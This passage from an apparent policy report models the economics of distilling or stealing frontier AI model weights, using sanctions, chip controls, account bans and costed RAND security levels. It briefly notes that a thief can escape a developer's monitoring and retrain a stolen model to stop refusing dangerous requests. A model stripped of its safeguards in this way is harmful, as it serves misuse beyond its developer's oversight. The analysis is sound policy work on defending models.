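Moonshot may also have had more time to distil Fable 5 for Kimi K3 than the disputed 15 days. scaling01 puts Fable's launch 37 days before K3's announcement, or June 9, and Raschka's figures give the same date. Moonshot would then have had five weeks, although the American restrictions on foreign access in June would have interrupted any campaign.

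Public behaviour is much weaker evidence about theft. A distiller has to send millions of requests to the victim's computers, so the victim can count them and has commercial reasons to publish the number. But a victim that discovers a theft may prefer to stay quiet. The absence of a confirmed public case would be strong evidence against theft only if most thefts became public.

Suppose rivals had stolen frontier weights ten times and each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none had become public would be 60%. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, it would be 0.1%. An observer who sees no public thefts and does not know the detection rate therefore cannot tell whether there were ten thefts or none. Large numbers of cyber operations can stay hidden. RAND reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the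 public learned the figure two years later from leaked documents.

States have stolen expensive technology before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. Its intellectual property cost the United States more than $50 billion, and China obtained many of the plans. This suggests that states will try to steal valuable secrets even when the owner works hard to protect them. The example tells us less about how much a thief would gain from stealing a model, because a country with stolen aircraft plans still has to build the aircraft, whereas one with stolen weights needs only chips to run them.

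Test results offer a limited check on whether a company is selling a stolen model. British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it completed 17 on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the assessment quoted by DSHR's Blog. An unaltered copy of one of those models would have done as well as the original. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible if closed models refused to answer questions about attacks, leaving Kimi K3 few examples to learn from. Moonshot may also have spent little effort on cyber skills, since scaling01 notes that none of the 35 benchmarks it published tests them.

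The result makes it unlikely that K3 is a copy of a leading American model. It does not rule out the possibility that Moonshot trained K3 on a stolen model's outputs without copying the model itself. Public tests would also miss a copy that an intelligence service kept for its own analysts.

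## How sanctions, account blocking and chip controls change the prices

Developers and governments can make copying more expensive without changing how the weights are secured. Developers can close accounts and check customers' identities, and governments can restrict chips, blacklist companies and cut them off from banks. Each measure changes a different term in the net-value calculation, so one that badly hurts a distiller may hardly affect a thief.

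| Measure | Term it changes | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and identity checks | Outlay on queries, and delay | Distillers |
| Chip controls | Outlay on computing | Firms training their own models, then distillers |
| Trade blacklists | Expected penalty, mainly as dearer chips | Firms that still buy American technology |
| Financial sanctions | Expected penalty, as lost business | Firms with foreign customers, banks or investors |

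### What a closed account costs

When a developer closes an account, the distiller has to pay for a new one. This adds to the price of every exchange:

added cost per exchange = cost of replacing an account ÷ exchanges completed before the ban

Alibaba's June figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account. If identity checks added $50 to the cost of replacing each of its 25,000 accounts, the campaign would cost $1.25 million more, or about 4 cents more per exchange. If Anthropic also closed accounts ten times as quickly, Alibaba would need ten times as many, and the extra cost would be $12.5 million.

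A large firm could pay that easily. The firm in the previous section's example spends $20 million on queries and would keep distilling until the bill passed $70 million. Distillers also recover quickly from bans. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that new accounts replaced within hours the ones Anthropic had closed.

Developers could close accounts faster if they pooled what they know. CNAS points out that when a distiller spreads a campaign over several providers, each sees only a fragment. It proposes a shared database of suspicious signals, modelled on the one internet companies use to remove terrorist material, and official guidance that sharing these signals does not break antitrust or privacy law. A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson 2026,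 *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Blocking may hurt a distiller more by delaying its work than by raising its expenses. One source blamed better safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's flagship model, a setback that can't be measured by spending on queries.

### What dearer chips do to each route

Chip controls raise the price of computing, either directly or by forcing a firm to use slower chips. The table shows how some of the earlier estimates would change if the price of a chip-hour doubled from $2 to $4.

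| What the rival pays for | At $2 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute behind a frontier model | $4.1–9.8 billion | $8.2–19.6 billion |
| Distilling broadly, including queries and staff | $124–305 million | $215–515 million |
| A year's chips to run a stolen model for 1,000 officials | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| A year's chips to run a stolen model for 10 million customers | $246 million | $492 million |

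Higher chip prices barely affect a state that wants a stolen model for its own officials. They hurt a firm that trains its own models most, and make distillation more attractive to it relative to independent training. Suppose the large firm in the earlier example spends everything except its query bill on computing. Doubling the price of chips raises the cost of independent training from $150 million to $300 million, but the cost of distilling rises only from $50 million to $80 million. The net value of distilling falls from $60 million to $30 million, while independent training goes from a gain of $10 million to a loss of $140 million.

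Chip controls make every route more expensive, but they also give firms a reason to switch to the one that uses the fewest chips. This fits Just Security's view of distillation as a way around the controls. However, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a Washington research institute, points out that the controls also limit how much a firm can distil.

How much more Chinese firms pay for chips depends on US export policy, which keeps changing. In January 2026, the Trump administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. Its default had been to refuse them. A month later, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, says the US could bargain with China over the controls or enforce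 them robustly, but that a middle path is more likely than either.

### Where American penalties stand

US officials have threatened Chinese developers with penalties for months, but as of early December 2026 they appear not to have penalised any developer for distillation. In its April 23 memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable, but the memorandum itself imposed no penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

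The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify distillers and punish them with export controls and sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for its passage.

The US government can already put firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Anyone sending a listed firm goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal. IAPS explains that officials can list a firm if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and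 more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

On November 24, Commerce announced that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List: a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought Nvidia chips (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)). Its stated reason, the risk that they would divert advanced chips, was unrelated to distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce did not claim in the rule that any diversion took place.

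Listing a firm may not stop it from buying a model's answers. According to CNAS, Commerce does not treat cloud computing or API access as items it controls, so an American provider might still be allowed to serve a listed company. Listed companies can also buy through new subsidiaries. Some Chinese firms have set these up within weeks, according to research by the risk consultancy Kharon, cited by Just Security. Commerce wrote a rule to cover any company at least half owned by a listed one, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. An analyst should check whether that rule is in force before estimating what a listing would cost.

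The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 carries harsher penalties. It requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy, and to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. The government first used the Act in February 2026. IAPS suggests assessing whether it could apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but acknowledges that treating a model's answers as trade secrets would be a novel reading of the law. Just Security would not begin with this Act for the same reason.

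In July, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect its interests (Global Times, *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). After the American advisory in September, it promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

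China has already retaliated over a related measure. In early June the United States named Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others as Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Two weeks later China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Global Times, 2026, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*). According to Just Security, minerals are China's most effective means of retaliation because the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

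### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and is certain to save $100 million in development costs. The company gains $90 million, so a penalty outweighs the gain only if:

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > $90 million

| Size of the penalty | Chance at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|
| $90 million | 100% |
| $180 million | 50% |
| $450 million | 20% |
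| $900 million | 10% |
| $1.8 billion | 5% |

A penalty below $90 million would not deter this company even if it were certain. Raising the price of queries helps little by itself. If account bans doubled the cost of the campaign to $20 million, the company would still gain $80 million, and the chance of a $900 million penalty needed to deter it would fall only from 10% to 9%.

An analyst can use a firm's spending on chips to estimate what being put on the Entity List would cost it. At the rate Epoch AI reports, MiniMax spends about $190 million a year on R&D compute. If a listing raised that cost by 30%, MiniMax would pay an extra $57 million a year, which would exceed $90 million in savings from distillation after about 19 months. If the chance of a listing were only 20%, the loss would have to reach $450 million to offset those savings, which would take nearly eight years. A firm that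 spends $5 billion a year on computing would pay an extra $1.5 billion a year, so a 6% chance of a one-year listing would be enough to offset the same savings. Blacklisting therefore threatens large firms more than small ones, unless their savings from distillation grow in proportion.

The relaxation of the chip rules in January made training cheaper for Chinese firms, but it also gave them more to lose from being listed, since a listed firm would again face a presumption of refusal. A firm that could not buy good American chips anyway would lose much less.

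A penalty also deters only to the extent that a company can avoid it by behaving well. The deterrent is the difference that distilling makes:

deterrent = (chance of the penalty if it distils − chance if it does not) × size of the penalty

If a firm thinks it has a 12% chance of a $1 billion penalty when it distils and a 5% chance when it doesn't, the deterrent is the $70 million difference in expected penalties, not the full $120 million, and the campaign is still profitable. The decision to hold back more than 100 approved listings for diplomatic reasons probably weakened the deterrent in this way, because Chinese firms could reasonably conclude that their chance of being listed depends more on relations between Washington and Beijing than on whether they distil. China's threats also lower the chance of a penalty, since the more a penalty would hurt the United States, the less likely the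 United States is to impose it.

### Why controls buy limited time

The cost of acquiring an AI capability also falls over time when the rules stay the same, for the reasons behind the follower's discount. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models the effect of this fall. Each actor in the model compares what a capability is worth to it with what the capability costs to acquire, so more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls.

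Added costs deter only some rivals. As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today, the cost halves every year, and a control doubles it.

| Actor | Value of the capability to it | Acquires it without the control | Acquires it with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $5 billion | Now | Now |
| Large firm | $400 million | After 1.3 years | After 2.3 years |
| Small group | $30 million | After 5.1 years | After 6.1 years |

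The state pays the higher price and goes ahead. The small group could not have afforded the capability for years, even without the control. For now, the control mainly affects the large firm, delaying it by a year. Sytsma would describe that firm as near the adoption margin.

The length of the delay depends on how fast costs fall:

delay in years = log(factor by which the control raises the cost) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year)

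*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that within two years the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth as much. At that pace, costs fall by a factor of 3.2 each year, so it would take about seven months to cancel out a control that doubles them and two years to cancel out one that raises them tenfold.

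Enforcement can take longer than that. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and listed the company in November 2026. Under the estimate used earlier for stolen know-how, the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, which would make it fall about eightfold in two years. Nvidia acted sooner, putting Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records.

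A control that doubles the cost of copying adds fewer dollars as that cost falls, whereas an expected penalty of $90 million stays at $90 million even if copying becomes free. But the expected penalty holds steady only if the government keeps catching the same share of distillers. If officials can build five solid cases a year and there are ten distillers, each has a 50% chance of facing a $900 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $450 million. With 100 distillers, the chance falls to 5% and the expected penalty to $45 million, which is too little to deter the campaign in the example.

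This is the enforcement burden in Sytsma's model. As more actors want a capability, the gap between that demand and the access a government will tolerate widens, and policing the gap may eventually take more resources than the government can sustain. Sytsma does not treat this as inevitable. A government can invest in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, and use the time it gains to prepare defences. It can also control the other things a person needs to turn an AI capability into a particular harm, which may stay scarce after the models have become common.

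The model is about reaching a fixed level of capability, but many rivals want to keep up with a leader who is still improving, and the price of doing that is rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, even though any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. Chip controls may therefore remain effective for much longer against a rival that wants parity than against one content with last year's best model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly suggests that controls aimed at relative performance may stay feasible after those aimed at an absolute level have failed.

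### The argument over imposing costs

IAPS, CNAS and Just Security want the US government to raise the price of distillation. IAPS argues that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, but went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with what they gained. Just Security calls the expected cost "near-zero". Developers can close accounts, but they cannot take away a rival's chips or bank accounts, so on this argument only a government can make the expected cost outweigh the gain.

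Just Security and CNAS disagree about whom to punish first. Just Security would start by putting three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, on the Entity List. The president would then declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and bar American cloud companies from supplying the developers with computing for training. If the developers still did not stop, he would freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. CNAS would freeze the resellers' American assets and forbid dealings with them from the outset. It would at first only bar American companies from selling cloud and AI services to the developers, and would freeze the developers' assets later if they carried on.

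Both plans move in stages. Just Security argues that imposing full sanctions at once would provoke retaliation and use up Washington's leverage, and it calls for clear conditions for lifting each penalty. Z.AI's history shows why those conditions matter. Commerce listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it over 17 days this summer. The threat of a listing could not deter a firm already on the list, and it isn't clear that giving up distillation would have got it removed.

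Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, warns that export controls and sanctions may do little if state-backed companies come to treat them as a cost of doing business. The Z.AI case fits that warning, but it is weaker evidence against penalties that are lifted once the distillation stops, which nobody seems to have tried. Sokhansanj also doubts that sanctions would stop distillation, and thinks they may work better as punishment or a foreign policy tool.

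Blocking access also creates a market for ways around the block. CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Ordinary customers of these transfer stations help pay for the networks that distillers use. If a crackdown tripled resellers' prices and drove away half their customers, their revenue would still rise by half, although they would have to spend some of it replacing accounts.

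Pursuing the resellers themselves is slow. When Microsoft sued the operators of one such service in December 2024, it named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. CNAS accepts that operators can dissolve and reappear under new names, and wants the Commerce Department to tell American providers how to spot them, for example by shared staff or payment channels. That would at least make each restart more expensive.

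The more a rival saves by distilling, the stronger the case for penalties, but the larger or more certain those penalties must be to deter it. If a $10 million campaign saves only $15 million, a 1% chance of a $500 million penalty would cancel the gain, but a gain that small is little reason to risk a trade dispute. If the campaign saves $1 billion, the case for acting is much stronger, but even a $1 billion penalty would need to be 99% certain to cancel the gain. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it. Sokhansanj wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to measure what distillation contributes before Congress adopts stronger measures.

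A badly drafted law could also raise costs for people who have done nothing wrong. Maldonado fears that such a law could make ordinary academic benchmarking a crime, or restrict American developers while foreign ones carry on. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Model Theft Act, describes concern that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of the terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect widen the scope of federal sanctions by changing its own terms.

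The report describes a proposal to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj draw much the same line, though Sokhansanj prefers to rely on the law against computer fraud. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, however, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough for a case under that law. CNAS limits its definition to distillation for foreign adversaries, which protects most American researchers, but it still counts evading "contractual" controls as unauthorised access.

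Critics also object that the government could add a company to the bill's public list of distillers based on an AI developer's accusation, without checking it independently. They want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for every company listed. That would protect innocent companies. By the earlier formula, it would also strengthen the deterrent, because a firm has more reason to stop distilling if it trusts that stopping will keep it off the list.

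## What better weight security is worth when other routes stay open

A lab that secures its weights still sells the model's answers, and a rival can train on those. American developers have spent heavily on cyber defences and on programmes to catch disloyal staff, but CNAS points out that distillation gets around both because it doesn't require the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage raises the question of why a lab should protect its weights if a rival can distil the model instead.

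There is a serious argument that a lab gets very little for its money when it spends hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent theft. The February campaigns would have cost at most about $10 million at list price, which is also RAND's budget limit for a standard operation by a leading state agency. A large developer that fails to steal a model can therefore distil it through the API for about the same amount, with a much better chance of getting something. Open models also reach the same level within months. Strict security slows the lab's own research too, so it may shrink the lead it is supposed to protect.

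### Putting a value on a prevented theft

The objection relies on what the rival pays, but security protects the lab against what the lab would lose. A $10 million query bill might cost the lab $1 billion in sales or almost nothing. The benefit of better security is:

benefit = fall in the chance of theft × (loss from theft − loss from the route the attacker uses instead)

In this invented example, a theft would cost a lab $5 billion, and distillation by the same rival would cost it $1 billion. Better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a blocked thief distils instead, each prevented theft saves the lab $4 billion, so the better security is worth $320 million a year (8% of $4 billion). If a blocked thief gives up, each prevented theft saves the full $5 billion, and the better security is worth $400 million a year.

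Many rivals will distil a model whether or not they also try to steal its weights. The benefit of better weight security then depends on how much harm theft would add to that from distillation.

| What the rival does | Expected yearly loss at a 10% chance of theft | At a 2% chance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up if it cannot steal | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Distils if it cannot steal | $1,400 million | $1,080 million | $320 million |
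| Distils anyway, and a theft raises the total loss to $5 billion | $1,400 million | $1,080 million | $320 million |
| Distils anyway, and a theft adds a further $5 billion | $1,500 million | $1,100 million | $400 million |

In this example, the open API reduces the value of weight security by at most a fifth. Weight security would lose all its value only if distillation cost the lab as much as theft.

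The objection is more persuasive as an argument about priorities. In the second row, distillation accounts for $980 million of the $1,080 million the lab still expects to lose after improving its security. Measures that cut the damage from distillation by a third would save about $330 million, slightly more than the weight security did. They would also make weight security more valuable, because distillation would be a worse alternative for a blocked thief. If distillation cost the lab $670 million, the benefit of weight security would rise from $320 million to about $350 million.

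### What a blocked thief does next

An attacker that cannot steal the weights may do best to use a free open model rather than distil. In the earlier comparison of routes, a state that had to pay for distillation itself expected to lose money on it. If the attacker used an open model, the lab would get close to the full $400 million benefit.

A thief could also go after the lab's training methods. If that cost the lab $2 billion, the benefit of protecting the weights would fall to $240 million. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, expects methods to be much harder to protect than weights. Dean compares smuggling out 1 kilobyte of important secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights, and calls this a millionfold difference. The difference is two-billionfold, which makes the argument stronger. Brundage also thinks that protecting most algorithmic secrets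 would cost too much, and wants labs to concentrate on the weights.

Stolen methods are most useful to a thief that can afford to train models. Weight security should therefore help a lab less if its main worry is a well-equipped competitor than if its main worry is an intelligence service.

Stealing another lab's weights is a third alternative. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, so a thief that cannot get into the best-protected lab may find a less careful lab's model nearly as useful.

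### When distillation is a poor substitute

Nobody outside a lab can query a model that the lab keeps to itself, so in the example the loss from distillation is zero and the benefit of security is the full $400 million. Such models may become more important. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. They expect that as labs get close to automating AI research, a frontier model's economic value will come more from the lab's own use than from customers.

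Keeping a model private does not completely prevent distillation. If a lab trains its public model on the private model's answers, anyone who distils the public model indirectly gets some of the private model's ability. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the things a lab must protect, because a thief could train on leaked outputs.

Some attackers can run a model but not train one. A small intelligence agency could not easily turn billions of purchased tokens into a good general model, which costs at least $120 million on the earlier estimates, but it could rent the 48 chips needed to run a stolen one. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that studied weight security, says a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

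Nevo worries more about such misuse than about competition, and argues that a dangerous stolen model remains dangerous after the lab has released a better one. That is true, but the estimate should count only the harm that the theft makes possible. Once an open model can do the same thing, the attacker no longer needs the stolen copy. If a stolen model would cause $12 billion of expected damage a year, and an open model will match it in six months, preventing the theft avoids about $6 billion of damage. The estimate should be higher if the damage is irreversible or if the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

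An exact copy is also better than an imitation. Brundage observes that even if DeepSeek partly distilled R1 from o1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. The practical gap can be larger than the gap in scores. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the best American models, but an attacker who needs to finish the whole sequence would get less than 60% as much value from it.

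### When the objection holds

Weight security is worth much less against a rival with a strong training programme. If the rival would soon have an equally good model anyway, with or without the API, stealing the leader's weights saves it only a little time. The rival's next-best route might still cost the lab $4 billion, so preventing the theft would save $1 billion and the annual benefit of better security would fall to $80 million.

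Better weight security also adds little protection for skills that are easy to imitate, such as the competition mathematics that DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1. If a model's commercial advantage lies mostly in such skills, distillation can take away nearly as much of that advantage as theft could.

Finally, a model that has been on sale for months has less left to protect, because distillers have had time to collect its answers and open models are catching up. If a model leads open models by six months and the losses from theft are spread evenly over that period, only a sixth of them remain after five months. According to RAND, securing particular copies no longer has any value once the developer publishes the weights.

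| Situation | Loss from theft | Loss from the next route | Yearly benefit of cutting the chance from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private model, or a thief that cannot train its own | $5 billion | 0 | $400 million |
| Model on sale, blocked thief distils | $5 billion | $1 billion | $320 million |
| Rival with strong training of its own | $5 billion | $4 billion | $80 million |
| Skill that is easy to imitate | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $40 million |
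| Model five months into a six-month lead | $0.83 billion | $0.17 billion | $53 million |
| Model with published weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lab should therefore protect its newest and least accessible models most strictly, and can relax the rules for a model as open models catch up with it. That would save some of the cost of security, which is harder to estimate than the benefit.

### What the higher levels demand

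RAND writes that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. SL4 also requires cutting systems down to what staff can fully check, which reduces productivity much more than the lower levels do. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it.

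The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are a waste of money if the first group is right, and SL5 does not provide its intended protection if the second group is right.

The 2026 draft standard for SL5, by Thiergart and colleagues, would cut the lab's development network off from the outside world. Computers with direct access to the weights would sit in further enclosures within that network, each inside a single facility, and would run only code that the lab had tested and signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present in the secure areas at all times. Large transfers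 between enclosures would travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. That is a serious restriction, since the illustrative frontier run would need 95,000 B200s to finish in 90 days.

Some of the equipment SL5 would require also doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for protections that SL5 would require the AI chip to provide itself, and that new hardware features take years to develop. *Implications of the AI security gap* notes a similar problem with software, since RAND would allow only programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, while researchers at a frontier lab use a very long list of outside software.

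Estimates of how long it would take to reach SL5 range from one year to five. Dean forecast that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, but only with a top-priority government effort and help from very capable AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that it could take five years of research and massive investment. The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants labs that have already built the facilities and bought the hardware to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

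### Why slower research costs more than guards

Brundage argues that slower research is the main cost of security, ahead of direct costs such as staff and equipment. The earlier spending figures support this. If the two-person rule required a lab to hire 100 more people at $350,000 each, it would cost $35 million a year. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute, roughly Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, loses $100 million of research for every 1% that security slows it down. A 3.2% slowdown would therefore cancel out the $320 million benefit in the example, even if security had no direct costs.

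That calculation counts lost research only as wasted money, but the competitive damage could be larger. Brundage thinks a measure that slowed a company's research by 50% would be untenable. At half speed, a lab would fall six months further behind its previous schedule every year, and leading labs are usually only a few months ahead.

Some protections interfere with research much less. A lab can start by reducing the number of people who can read the whole weights file. Nevo gives the example of 50 employees with full access, each of whom the lab is 98% confident won't leak the weights. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten such employees, it would be 18%. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

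Limiting how much data can leave the building is another relatively cheap measure, at least for a private model. The stolen model in the earlier example filled 3 terabytes, and one copy produced 680 million tokens a day, or 2.7 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. If the lab allowed only that much data out, a thief who took over the entire connection would need three years to remove the weights. But a service with 10 million customers would send out 200 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes, a day, and the same thief would need less than four days. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which work poorly for a popular model unless the lab splits the traffic between many separate connections.

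Distillation is the weakest substitute for stealing the weights when only a lab's own staff use the model. These models are also the easiest to isolate, because the lab can disconnect them from the outside world, which it can't do with a model it sells access to online.

### When one more level pays

A lab should decide on each security level separately, because a large benefit from reaching SL3 does not justify the cost of SL5. The next table uses the $4 billion net loss from the example and a lab with $10 billion of R&D compute. The chances of theft and the costs are illustrative.

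| Step | Yearly chance of theft | Benefit | Direct cost | Cost of slower research | Net benefit to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | 25% to 10% | $600 million | $50 million | $50 million (0.5%) | +$500 million |
| SL3 to SL4 | 10% to 2% | $320 million | $150 million | $200 million (2%) | −$30 million |
| SL4 to SL5 | 2% to 0.5% | $60 million | $500 million | $1,000 million (10%) | −$1,440 million |

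With these figures, SL3 is clearly worth it. SL4 falls just short, because a rival that cannot steal the model can still distil it (the substitution objection). For a private model, which nobody can distil, the benefit of SL4 rises to $400 million and the lab comes out $50 million ahead. If SL4 slowed research by less than 1.7%, it would also be worth it for a model that the lab sells access to. SL5 would be worth it only if the net loss from a theft exceeded $100 billion.

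The chance of theft is the most uncertain input, and it does not follow from the definition of a security level. Dean counts a lab as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months by the matching class of attacker. One such attempt a year would mean a 5% chance of theft, already more than the 2% in the table, and six independent attempts a year would mean a 26% chance. The chance of theft from a lab at SL4 would be as low as 2% only if the lab did better than Dean's standard or if serious attempts were rare.

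The current risk of theft may also be higher than the table assumes. Dean reports a strong consensus among participants at security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and takes this as a sign that labs are far from able to prevent it. If that meant an 80% chance over five years, the yearly chance would be about 28%. Cutting it to 5% would be worth $900 million a year to the lab in the example. That would easily cover the cost of SL4 and more than half the cost of SL5.

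### What the lab does not pay for

A lab's own losses are only part of the damage from a theft. If a foreign military used a stolen model against other countries, the lab might not lose any customers. Brundage notes that the public might never learn of a breach, in which case users and national security would be harmed while the company lost neither money nor reputation. A breach can also go undetected for a long time. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributes to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had undetected access to American government departments and large companies for about 14 months.

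Suppose a theft costs other people $16 billion on top of the lab's $4 billion. Moving from SL3 to SL4 then has a total benefit of $1.6 billion a year for a cost of $350 million, so the public would want the lab to do it even though the lab itself would lose $30 million. SL5 would still cost $1.2 billion more than it saved. A theft would have to cause more than $100 billion of damage to justify SL5, which is conceivable for a model that could automate AI research or help people make new biological weapons, but not for most models on sale today.

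Competition widens the gap between what is good for a lab and what is good for everyone. Suppose three labs have equally good models and a thief will take whichever is easiest to steal. If the thief's first target improves its security, the thief robs another lab, and the first target still has to compete with a stolen model as good as its own. If that competition costs it $4 billion, and the theft of its own model would have cost it $5 billion, its benefit from acting alone is only $80 million. If all three labs improve their security, the thief can only distil a model, so the first target's benefit rises to $320 million and the other two labs gain as well. Each lab might therefore be willing to pay for SL4 only if the others did too.

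Anthropic gives much the same reason for a change it made this year. It had previously treated very strong security for more capable models as its own commitment, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry, once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate top-tier research. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer held back while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to maintain its existing protections and to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

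In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic concluded that meeting some of its old commitments alone would be prohibitively costly. They agree that the collective problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blog AI Lab Watch considers even SL3 or SL4, the highest levels companies had promised in their published plans when it reviewed them, very inadequate for powerful AI. It argues that if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without falling behind.

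### Who could pay the difference

Governments have dealt with similar gaps in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemical plants and health records. Officials and industry bodies created these regimes because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study also compares four approaches for AI, ranging from binding government standards to voluntary cooperation. Binding standards would provide the most protection against foreign states and impose the heaviest burden on companies, while voluntary cooperation would provide the least protection and impose the lightest burden.

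The cost table omits an advantage of a rule that covers every lab. If SL4 slows all American labs by 2%, none of them falls behind another. They could still fall behind foreign developers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements might help Chinese companies and make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

Brundage wants labs and governments to share the cost of developing security technology. Suppose $300 million of the $500 million direct cost of SL5 pays for research that five labs could use. If the labs split that $300 million equally, each lab's direct cost falls to $260 million. The $1 billion cost of slower research remains, so sharing helps most if the money goes into tools that let researchers work at nearly their normal speed.

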